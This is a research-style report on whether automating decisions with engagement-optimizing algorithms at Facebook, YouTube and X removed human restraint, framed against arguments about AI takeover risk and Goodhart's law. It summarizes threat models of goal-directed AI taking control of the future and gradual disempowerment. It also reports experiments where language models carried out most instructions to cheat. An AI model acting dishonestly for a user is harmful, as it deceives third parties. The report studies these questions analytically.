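# Organizations that hand a metric to algorithms: did removing human judgment end institutional restraint?

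## What restrains organizations, and what automation could remove

Most organizations use numbers to guide some of their decisions. A newspaper counts its readers, a trading firm tracks its daily profit, and a landlord records the rent from each apartment. Such a number, or metric, stands for something the organization wants but can't measure as easily. Organizations run by people seldom push a metric as far as they could. An editor might reject a headline that would have drawn more clicks, or a leasing agent might spare a good tenant a rent increase. In this report, "institutional restraint" means this tendency to stop short.

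Over the past few decades, many organizations have handed part of their work to optimizers. An optimizer is a procedure, now usually software, that searches for the actions that raise a metric most. Social media companies use them to rank what people see, trading firms to buy and sell within fractions of a second, advertisers to bid for ad space, and landlords to set rents.

These businesses are relevant to a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some researchers fear that a very capable AI system with a slightly wrong goal would ruin everything else in pursuing it. Skeptics answer that human institutions have had slightly wrong goals for centuries without destroying the world. How reassuring this is depends on what restrained those institutions, and on whether those restraints remain once software makes the decisions.

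### Grace's argument about corporations

Katja Grace (2022) developed the skeptical argument in detail in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future). Grace first lays out the case for alarm in three steps. The first is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful, because training may produce them unintentionally, and because a system with inconsistent preferences has some reason to make them consistent. The second is that these goals will be bad, because nobody knows how to specify what humans care about or reliably put a chosen goal into a machine, while it is easy to find goals that are useful for a time and disastrous later, such as maximizing a company's revenue. The third is that systems with bad goals and greater abilities than people will take control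 of the future, either suddenly or by accumulating money and influence over years.

Grace then restates the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody can give a corporation exactly the aims society would wish, and pursuing revenue without limit could do great harm. Large corporations can do things far beyond any individual, and they gather power. A couple of points, such as the one about machine-learning training, don't apply to corporations, but Grace thinks the argument doesn't need them. The argument therefore implies that we should expect corporations to destroy the world or take it over. Grace grants that they cause real trouble, but few people regard them as a threat to human survival, so the argument proves too much.

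Grace suggests several reasons the argument might apply to AI but not to corporations. Corporations consist of humans, who can restrain them somewhat. Corporations also may not be smart enough, or coherent enough, meaning that their parts do not all work toward one consistent goal. Any of these reasons may be correct, but anyone who relies on one has to add it to the original argument and show that it is true of corporations but not of AI.

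Defenders of the original case respond mostly with an argument about scale. A corporation has no clear way of becoming more powerful than the rest of humanity, because it employs only a small fraction of the world's people, who share its aims only in part and are hard to coordinate. AI systems, on this view, can grow in capability well past the point where groups of humans stall. The defenders concede that economic incentives might lead somewhere terrible in the long run, but far more slowly than AI is improving. Executives also have a personal reason for restraint, since one who commits a crime for the firm's benefit risks prison while most of the gain goes to other people.

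This is a fair answer about extinction, but it doesn't address the everyday case in which a company already has the power to do a particular harm and someone inside declines to do it.

A firm that hands decisions to an optimizer comes close to running an experiment on that everyday case, because it removes some of the humans while keeping the corporate goal, the owners and the law. The experiment is confounded, because software also changes the other items on Grace's list. It outperforms a clerk at the narrow task, and it applies one metric the same way across a million decisions, whereas fifty clerks would each have applied it differently.

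Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) state the worry in its most general form in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labor and thought. If that need goes away, the second reason weakens. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may also pursue those rewards more effectively. Their argument is about whole societies. An automated advertising desk is a very small instance of it, but a useful one because it has already happened.

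### Goodhart's law

Restraint matters only if pursuing a metric without limit does damage. The usual reason to expect damage is Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when someone uses it for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025). The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

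In a made-up example of this mechanism, a video site wants viewers to be glad of how they spent their evening, but it measures minutes watched. Each clip it queues adds ten minutes. The first few are enjoyable, but later ones cut into sleep. A queue of *x* clips produces 10*x* minutes of viewing and an evening worth, say, 10*x* − *x*² points on a survey.

| Clips queued | Minutes watched | Value to the viewer |
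|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 30 | 21 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 |
| 6 | 60 | 24 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 120 | −24 |

Minutes and value both rise as the queue grows to five clips. A manager who had tried every length from one to five clips would find a correlation of 0.96 between them and feel safe using minutes as the metric. Beyond five, each additional clip raises the metric and lowers the value. Someone building the queue by hand might stop at four because a fifth felt like too much, but an optimizer that maximizes only minutes keeps adding clips until none are left.

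Other things could still limit the optimizer. If the page has room for only six clips, the viewer ends up with 24 points out of a possible 25, and hardly anyone will notice that the metric was wrong. An optimizer's action space is the set of actions it can take, and here a small one protects the viewer. The company could also survey its viewers and reject any change that lowers their survey scores. Engineers call this kind of second measure a guardrail, and it would hold the queue at five clips.

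The trouble at the video site fits what *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls extremal Goodhart, in which optimization goes beyond the range where the metric and the aim were correlated. The paper takes the term from a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which includes three other types. In regressional Goodhart, the metric and the aim are imperfectly correlated, so selecting strongly for the metric also selects for the error, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. In causal Goodhart, the metric is correlated with the aim but doesn't cause it, so raising the metric doesn't advance the aim. In adversarial Goodhart, other people learn what the metric rewards and game it, which is a persistent problem for any system that ranks content or sells advertising.

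Majka and El-Mhamdi treat the metric as the true goal plus a discrepancy and ask what happens to the goal as one selects for higher values of the metric. If both parts are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the goal keeps rising. When the parts are independent and the goal's variance is three times the discrepancy's, the goal still rises by about three quarters of a point for each extra point of the metric. They call this benign, even though the correlation between metric and goal falls to zero among the top scores. But if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, so that enormous errors are fairly common, a very high score is mostly error. In one such example, where large errors also tend to accompany low values of the goal, Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the goal falls toward its minimum as the metric rises. An earlier paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application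 to value alignment* (2024), found that metric and goal can become negatively correlated among the top scores.

Researchers disagree about which pattern to expect. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that for general-purpose AI under strong optimization, the harmful pattern is plausibly the default, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that some proxies never become harmful, and that the effect depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment. This more guarded view seems the better starting point for a company running one optimizer on one task, because the company can survey its customers as it goes and may detect the breaking point after passing it. By then customers may already have been harmed, and the company will detect the problem only if someone is checking.

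### Where people can stand

Very few organizations have removed people altogether. Somebody still chooses the metric, its weights and its limits (objective-setting). Somebody may also decide each action, such as a headline, a trade or a rent, or be able to reject it (case-by-case judgment, where a rejection is an override). And somebody outside the system, such as a regulator, a court, a stock exchange or an executive, may be able to stop it entirely. A firm that brings in an optimizer usually gives up case-by-case judgment and keeps the rest.

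European law groups some of these powers together. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarizes it, the people overseeing an AI system should be able to disregard an output, override a decision, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The difference between these powers matters for restraint because a stop button halts the whole system, so overseers can't use it to reject one tasteless headline and let the next one through.

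Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how computers changed the role of officials' judgment. Officials at the Dutch student-grants office once knew many of their applicants, phoned to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. The office had begun to mechanize by the mid-1960s. Computers at first stored records and printed decisions, then took over more and more of the assessment, and the office had to formalize whatever it wanted them to do. In agencies that fully automated their assessments, system analysts and software designers became the key actors.

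The old discretion could also be unfair. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Case-by-case judgment is not necessarily restrained or kind, so showing that its loss removed restraint requires separate evidence that people had been using it to hold back.

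Automation can also displace people's judgment while they keep their posts. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor, describes "quasi-automation", in which a person formally decides but in practice accepts whatever the machine recommends. Police officers in Durham, England, had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but often followed an algorithm's risk score. When the British exam regulator standardized grades by algorithm in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. An organization chart is therefore weak evidence of who decides. Better evidence would be how often people reject the machine's choice and what consequences they face when they do.

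*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments relevant to both the person who sets a goal and the person who carries out the task. Participants rolled a die in private ten times and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. When people reported for themselves, 95% were honest. When they had to tell a machine exactly which number to report for each roll, about 75% were honest. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were honest.

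In further experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for language models. The human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 60% in a game about taxes and about 95% in the die game. The models' cheating fell most when the user's instructions explicitly banned the particular lie, but it usually didn't stop entirely.

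The refusals are direct evidence that a person asked to carry out instructions can limit cheating. The dial results suggest that restraint also depends on whoever sets the objective, because people asked for more cheating once they no longer had to spell it out. However, the stakes were cents and the human agents had no career to protect, so an employee with a mortgage and a sales quota might refuse much less often.

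### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that when an organization moves case-by-case judgment from people to an optimizer, and the metric, the competition and the available actions stay the same, it pursues the metric further and does more harm to whatever the metric leaves out. This would happen because nobody remains who can decline a single action. If that is right, a person should stop sooner than an algorithm given the same options and goal. Records from before the change should contain overrides that cost the organization money, and giving people back a real power to override should restore some of the restraint. If people with the same options and goal push just as hard as the algorithm, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

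Competition might explain the change instead. A firm whose rivals chase a metric has to chase it too or lose business, whether people or algorithms make its decisions. Some writers think this pressure can push a whole industry toward an outcome that no one in it wants. If competition is the cause, people in hard-pressed firms should have dropped their restraint before any software arrived, and automated firms with little competition should behave moderately. Competition may also be the reason firms automate. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up. Competition and automation would then tend to occur together, so the informative cases are the unusual firms that have only one of them.

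Organizations may never have had much restraint to lose. An editor who doesn't know how many people read each headline cannot maximize that number, so what looks like good taste may be partly ignorance. If sharper measurement and faster search caused the change in behavior, it should begin when organizations get the data, even where people still approve every action. Giving people the same data should also remove most of the difference between their choices and the algorithm's.

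Alternatively, managers may have wanted the metric pursued all along, and software finally did it for them. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) lists current business practices among the things that make Goodhart failures worse. If this explanation is right, memos and meeting notes should show that managers read warnings and set them aside, or raised weights on purpose. Outcomes should also change soon after managers revise the objective, even when the automation stays the same. The dial experiment hints at a mixture, in which the chance to delegate leads managers to set greedier objectives.

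None of these accounts explains why the damage stopped where it did. People who set the objectives, or who could intervene from outside, may have limited it. Or the optimizer may have had too few options to do more damage, as on the video site with room for six clips. Researchers have also studied this possibility formally, in work on objectives that omit something people value. If the lack of options limited the harm, giving the optimizer more of them should increase it, even with the same metric and staff.

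Five questions, put to each case, help to tell the explanations apart:

1. What exactly did the organization automate, and who had made those decisions before?
2. Which people stayed, and did they set the objective, judge single actions, or only watch?
3. How strong was the competition, and did it change when the software came in?
4. What could the optimizer do: reorder a list, name a price, send an order, or more than that?
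5. What stopped it, if anything did: a guardrail, a manager, an outside authority, or a shortage of further moves?

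## Facebook and YouTube: people choosing and revising an engagement target

Facebook and YouTube use optimizers to choose what billions of people see. For years both companies measured success largely by engagement, recorded behavior such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. Employees choose what the software maximizes, but not which post or video a particular person sees next. Much of their reasoning has become public through leaked documents, engineers' papers and lawsuits that reached trial in 2026.

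### How a feed is ranked

The software first gathers candidates, such as recent posts from a user's friends and groups. YouTube has far more to choose from, so one neural network cuts millions of videos down to a few hundred and a second one scores those, as the Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin explained in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). In a typical feed, a model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate, such as liking it or commenting on it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the candidates by their totals. For a user *u* and a post *p*:

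score(*u*, *p*) = Σ *w*ₐ × P(*a* | *u*, *p*)

The sum runs over the possible actions *a*. P(*a* | *u*, *p*) is the predicted probability that the user takes action *a* on the post, and *w*ₐ is the weight the company has given that action.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a comment 30 and an angry-face reaction 5. These weights resemble the ones Facebook adopted in 2018, but the probabilities below are made up.

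| | Friend's holiday photo | Infuriating news story |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability of a comment | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability of an angry reaction | 0 | 0.06 |
| Score if an angry reaction counts 5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Score if an angry reaction counts 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

When the angry reaction has a weight of 5, the news story comes first. If an engineer sets that weight to zero, the photo comes first, even though the posts and the user are the same. The order flips at a weight of about 3.3.

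Companies also demote some kinds of posts, for example by multiplying their scores by a fraction. Before they change a weight or add a demotion, they usually run an A/B test, in which a small random share of users gets the new version and analysts compare them with everyone else. Managers see the average effect on a very large number of people, and can approve a change after looking at only a handful of the posts it moves up or down.

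### YouTube: from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube favored the videos that people were most likely to click. Uploaders learned to attract clicks with misleading titles and thumbnails, and viewers left once they saw the real video. YouTube then made watch time its main metric. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, recalled in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%, but the company kept the change.

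Covington and colleagues described how to train a ranking model to target watch time. They trained theirs on records of videos that YouTube had shown users, including those the users didn't click. They weighted each showing that led to a click by the seconds watched, and gave every other showing a weight of one. If YouTube showed a video *N* times, and users clicked *k* times and watched for *T* seconds in all, the model learned odds of about *T*/(*N* − *k*). Few showings lead to a click, so this is close to *T*/*N*, the average seconds watched per showing.

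A deceptive video might get 60 clicks in 1,000 showings, from people who leave after 40 seconds, while an honest video gets 20 clicks in 1,000 showings, from people who stay for 300 seconds. The deceptive video gets three times as many clicks, but the model's estimate of its watch time is 2,400/940, or about 2.6 seconds per showing, compared with 6,000/980, or about 6.1 seconds, for the honest one.

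In late 2012, YouTube's managers set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level at the time. Goodrow, who championed the goal, recounts this in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018). YouTube reached the goal in October 2016. Before then, the staff stopped recommending some tabloid-style videos, such as one whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. Three weeks later, watch time was down by half a percent. Managers stood by the decision, and after three months watch time had more than recovered.

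The people who set the objective showed modest restraint when they accepted a loss on their own metric without knowing that it would reverse. Because it did reverse, the episode is weak evidence about what they would have done if the loss had been permanent.

Minutes watched can also include minutes that people regret. YouTube began asking some users to rate videos they had watched, and counted only viewing that earned four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer a survey, so engineers trained a model to predict their ratings. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), by Zhe Zhao and colleagues, describes a system for picking the next video that predicted both engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. It combined the predictions by weighted multiplication, and engineers tuned the weights by hand. The training data couldn't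 settle how much extra viewing was worth a less satisfied viewer, so people had to decide.

In January 2019, YouTube also began recommending fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. One example is a video promoting a fake cure for a serious illness. Human evaluators rated a sample of videos under written guidelines, and a model extended their ratings to the rest. By the end of that year, according to YouTube, Americans were spending 70% less time on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Mark Bergen reported in *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant* (2019) that YouTube had earlier rejected a proposal by Yonatan Zunger, then an engineer at Google, to keep videos near the line out of recommendations.

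Jonathan Stray and colleagues collected cases of this kind in *What Are You Optimizing For?* (2021). They found that companies usually ask people to label examples of the value at stake, train a classifier on the labels, and use its output in the ranking. This has worked for several problems, but companies address them one at a time and seldom involve users. A harm may still register as success on the main metric until somebody identifies it.

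### Facebook: meaningful social interactions

Facebook changed its main metric in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" among friends and family over passive viewing, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. The company also had a commercial motive. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported from internal documents that users had been commenting and posting less, which worried the company.

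The new metric, MSI, gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to the relationship between the people involved.

A comment is a reasonable sign that a post has brought people together, but arguments also produce comments, often dozens. Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were now doing best. European political parties told the company they had moved toward attacks because attacks spread furthest. The social media staff of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Facebook's researchers warned in memos that the change was having unhealthy side effects on politics and news.

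These reports fit the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law, with political parties among those gaming the metric. They also complicate the idea that a feed's action space is small. The software can only reorder posts, but the new order may change what people post.

The weight on angry reactions has the clearest history, which Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus traced in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021). From 2017, Facebook counted every emoji reaction as five likes. A staff member warned at the time that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Facebook cut the angry reaction to four likes in 2018, then cut all reactions to one and a half in 2020, and later that year set the angry reaction to zero. With the made-up probabilities in the table, the cut to four would still leave the news story ahead of the photo, at 0.64 to 0.60, but the cut to one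 and a half would put the photo first.

After Facebook cut the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook was unaffected. So for about three years Facebook had kept a weight that did harm and, as far as this test could detect, brought in no extra activity. This suggests that slow or timid revision was part of the problem, along with greed for engagement.

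### Earlier attempts to soften the feed

Warnings about Facebook's algorithms began before MSI. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a Facebook sociologist, on political groups in Germany. Lee found extremist content in more than a third of the large groups and concluded that Facebook's recommendation tools led to 64% of all joins to extremist groups. Another team told senior executives in a 2018 presentation that the algorithms exploited people's attraction to divisiveness and, if left unchecked, would feed users more of it to hold their attention.

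Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, joined Facebook in January 2017 to lead a team working on the feed's harms. He wanted to reduce the influence of hyperactive users. Under the engagement metrics, someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 items influenced the ranking more than someone who did so with 15. The hyperactive accounts were far more partisan on average, and a few seemed active for 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. His proposal, "Sparing Sharing", would have reduced the spread of posts that these accounts disproportionately favored.

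By then, every significant change of this kind needed approval from Facebook's policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments as well as its engineering managers. Employees nicknamed the process "Eat Your Veggies". Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, and other executives objected that Sparing Sharing would unfairly hurt enthusiastic users. People who heard the debate recalled that Kaplan used the example of Girl Scouts promoting their cookies. After hearing both sides in a short meeting, Zuckerberg approved the change but cut its weighting by 80%. According to people briefed on the meeting, he also asked the staff not to bring him anything like that again.

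Horwitz and Seetharaman also reported arguments for the vetting. Lindsey Shepard, a former marketing director who helped set it up, thought that engineers might let their politics influence the platform and that some had overcorrected after the 2016 election. Kaplan said he was trying to bring discipline and rigor to the process. These concerns are reasonable when a few people adjust a feed used by a large share of humanity. But the vetting applied to changes meant to reduce harm, so their proponents had to persuade departments whose jobs included protecting Facebook's growth and political standing.

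### The "bad for the world" test

In November 2020, a team of Facebook engineers and data scientists shared on the company's internal network its findings from experiments titled "P(Bad for the World)". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported the experiments in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a few weeks after the US presidential election.

The team had asked users whether particular posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". This alarmed some employees, and it is what one would expect if the ranking favored posts that users disapproved of. The survey alone doesn't prove that the ranking was responsible, because a post that reaches many people also reaches more of those who dislike it, and people may share upsetting news for good reasons.

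The team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts in the feed. In early tests, users saw less objectionable material but also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched the number of visits, which the company called sessions. The researchers wrote in their summary that the results were good except for the decrease in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach."

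In the second experiment, the team demoted more posts, but less strongly. A weaker demotion can leave a bad post at the top of the feed. Halving the score of the infuriating news story in the table would lower it from 0.70 to 0.35, well below the photo, but a 10% cut would lower it only to 0.63, and the story would stay on top. The weaker version left more objectionable posts in users' feeds, but it didn't reduce their sessions or the time they spent, and Facebook approved it.

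In this test, the team used sessions to protect the business rather than users, and looked for the largest reduction in harm it could get without reducing visits. Meta, Facebook's parent company, later set a similar limit on how much advertising revenue a team policing advertisers could give up.

A fall in sessions doesn't by itself show whether users were better or worse off. Some may have missed posts they enjoyed. Others may have been opening the app out of habit or to check on an argument, and been glad to do it less. A follow-up survey could have helped distinguish these groups, but the summary treated the fall as a drawback.

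### Changes for emergencies only

Facebook's managers could act quickly when they thought it necessary. Days after the 2020 election, employees showed Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were spreading widely. They proposed giving more weight to "news ecosystem quality", and Zuckerberg agreed. This was a secret score that Facebook assigned to publishers based on signals about their journalism, and it normally played a minor role. Roose and colleagues reported that mainstream publishers such as CNN and NPR then became much more visible, while hyperpartisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible.

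Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent, and John Hegeman, who oversaw the feed, said the company would study and learn from them. The change had been one of the "break glass" measures that Facebook prepared for a contested election. The company could evidently raise the weight within days and had reasons for lowering it again. One may have been the unknown effect on time spent, and another could have been discomfort at ranking publishers by a score the publishers couldn't see.

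Facebook also limited how far it applied the proposals about reshares. Its ranking included a prediction of the further interactions a post would get as people passed it along, which raised the score of posts likely to travel through long chains of users. By 2020, the company had removed this prediction from the ranking of posts on civic and health topics, but not on others.

An undated internal post, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a proposed test of three changes: removing the value for all posts, slowing posts that moved quickly down a chain of reshares, and demoting posts at least two reshares away from the original. The month-long test would cover 4% of users in most of the countries that Facebook considered most at risk of violence, excluding the United States. A quarter of those users would be a control group.

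The team explained that its software failed to recognize many civic posts in those countries, so a rule limited to civic posts left gaps. A rule that applied to every post wouldn't depend on recognizing the topic. The team thought it would also be easier to defend, because Facebook wouldn't be judging individual pieces of content. They planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation, along with "core growth metrics" such as MSI and sessions, and they described the changes as meant for crises.

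In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the feed's harms, briefed Zuckerberg on several proposals, including one to remove the boost for posts that were likely to travel through long chains of reshares. According to Hagey and Horwitz, she wrote to colleagues afterward that Zuckerberg didn't think the company could apply the change broadly. She said he was open to testing it, but Facebook wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Her message is unusually direct evidence about a person setting an objective, because it states the condition for restraint in advance.

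### The company's defense, and what the managers chose

Facebook disputed that it put growth first. Its spokesman Joe Osborne told Roose and colleagues that the company never changed the feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent, and that the employees who had talked to them had no authority over such decisions. Rosen also answered complaints about two shelved projects. One would have notified users who had interacted with false news, and Rosen said it hadn't worked as well as hoped. The other would have demoted posts that attracted hateful comments. Facebook applied it to groups but not to pages, because on pages it could punish publishers for what their followers wrote and let attackers get a page demoted by filling it with abuse. Rosen said neither politics nor lost usage was the reason.

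The objection about hateful comments is a good one, since any rule that demotes posts based on their comments lets hostile commenters get a post demoted. Osborne's denial is narrower than it sounds, because a drop in sessions can decide the outcome even if people also considered other things, and the team cited that drop in its own summary as the reason for trying something else.

Facebook is an awkward test of the hypothesis about human judgment because nobody ever ranked its feed by hand, so there are no earlier human decisions to compare with the algorithm's. Automation did mean that an employee who disliked what the feed was promoting couldn't simply decline to promote it, as an editor can with a story. The employee had to propose a change to the weights, test it and persuade executives. Many employees did show restraint, arguing for less engagement and less harm, but they lacked the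 authority to make those changes themselves.

The people with that authority saw figures for both sides of the trade-off. This counts against the explanation that harm grows solely because automation leaves no human in a position to notice it. It fits better with the explanation that managers wanted the metric pursued within limits. Facebook's managers approved a weaker demotion when they could have approved none, and YouTube's managers accepted a 20% fall in views.

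Measuring engagement probably made restraint harder too. A newspaper editor who turns down a lurid headline seldom learns how many readers the decision lost. Facebook's tests showed how much engagement each restraint would lose, so managers had to defend the loss. The tests also measured harms that an editor could only have guessed at, but executives treated the two measurements differently. This evidence doesn't establish how engagement ranking affects users' views, which other researchers have studied by switching the ranking on and off.

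### The 2026 trials

Courts began to examine these choices in 2026. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM or Kaley, who had started using YouTube at age 6 and Meta's Instagram at 9. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reported that the jury awarded $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Ten of the 12 jurors found that the companies had known that their platforms' design or operation was, or was likely to be, dangerous to minors and had failed to warn of it adequately. Earlier that week, a jury in New Mexico had also found against Meta over harm to children.

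Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from responsibility for what their users post, so the judge told the Los Angeles jurors to ignore the content Kaley saw. Her lawyers focused instead on endless feeds, automatic playback and notifications. The verdict is therefore about features that people designed, and it is little evidence of whether ranking one post over another did harm. It also concerns a single user, and the jurors had to find only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her troubles.

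Meta argued that those troubles came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it is a video platform, more like television than social media, and that Kaley had averaged about a minute a day on its endless feed of short videos. Both companies pointed to the safety tools they offered.

On June 9, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied the companies a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). She also upheld the punitive damages and rejected a First Amendment defense (MLex, *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict*, 2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7 (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social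 media addiction verdict*, 2026), and YouTube filed its own less than a week later (Huamani, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform*, 2026).

Thousands of similar suits were pending. Meta settled the next one in Los Angeles with an 18-year-old from Mississippi in late October, during jury selection. *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reported that she and a 16-year-old girl would continue their case against Snap, which runs Snapchat. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* confirmed that Snap was the only defendant left.

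A larger case against Meta, brought by a coalition of states, went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, on August 18. The states accused Meta of designing features to addict children and hiding the risks, which Meta denied. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company put profit ahead of safety and concentrated on how often and how long people used its products. On August 26, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). Averaged over the ten years, the annual payment would be less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

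The terms of Meta's settlement may matter more than the money. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Meta must also offer them a feed that isn't personalized, hide the number of likes from them, and give an independent auditor wide access. The time limits don't change the ranking formula, but they restrict how long it can operate on a teenager. Teenagers can avoid personalized ranking by choosing the other feed, though many may never do so.

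Meta also made part of the deal depend on its rivals. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit drops to one hour and the nightly block lengthens. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and paying a matching sum between them. C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, said that success "depends on all other social media platforms following Meta's lead" (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). Meta may have wanted these terms because it expected teenagers to move to a less restricted app, or because it wanted its competitors to bear the same costs. In either case, it was unwilling to accept the strictest limits alone.

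## The X feed: experiments that switch engagement ranking on and off

To learn how engagement ranking affects users, researchers need an unranked feed for comparison. X, called Twitter until July 2023, had one. Its default feed, "For You", mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from strangers, in an order chosen by software. In 2023, users could switch to a "Following" tab, which listed posts from followed accounts, newest first. Outside researchers could therefore run experiments without the company's cooperation. X has also published much of its ranking code, so the public can see much of what its staff decide and what they leave to the software.

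### What people still decide at X

In January 2026, X released code for a "For You" feed built around a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. X's engineers adapted the design from Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to the documentation, they had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is an input that an engineer chose to measure, such as how often two users reply to each other. The version Twitter published in 2023 had hundreds of them, according to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

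In the new system, one network turns a user's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each post. The software picks the strangers' posts whose numbers best match the user's and adds recent posts from followed accounts. The transformer then estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions on each of these posts. Eleven are reactions X welcomes, such as liking the post or lingering on it. The other four are marking it "not interested", muting its author, blocking its author, and reporting it. As at Facebook, the software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.

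The engineers no longer specify which signs make a post relevant, but they still decide which reactions count and by how much. They also wrote rules that apply outside the transformer. Filters remove spam, gore, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts containing words the user has muted. Another rule lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, so that one account can't fill the feed.

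The January release left out the weights. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In May, X (2026) added a small trained model, spam-detection software and the code that places advertisements, but the documentation still gave no values for the weights.

Twitter had been more open about them in 2023, when it became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. A like counted half as much as a retweet, while a reply that the tweet's author then answered counted as much as 75 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*. The code also increased the reach of paying subscribers. Employees had typed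 in these preferences rather than having a model learn them from data.

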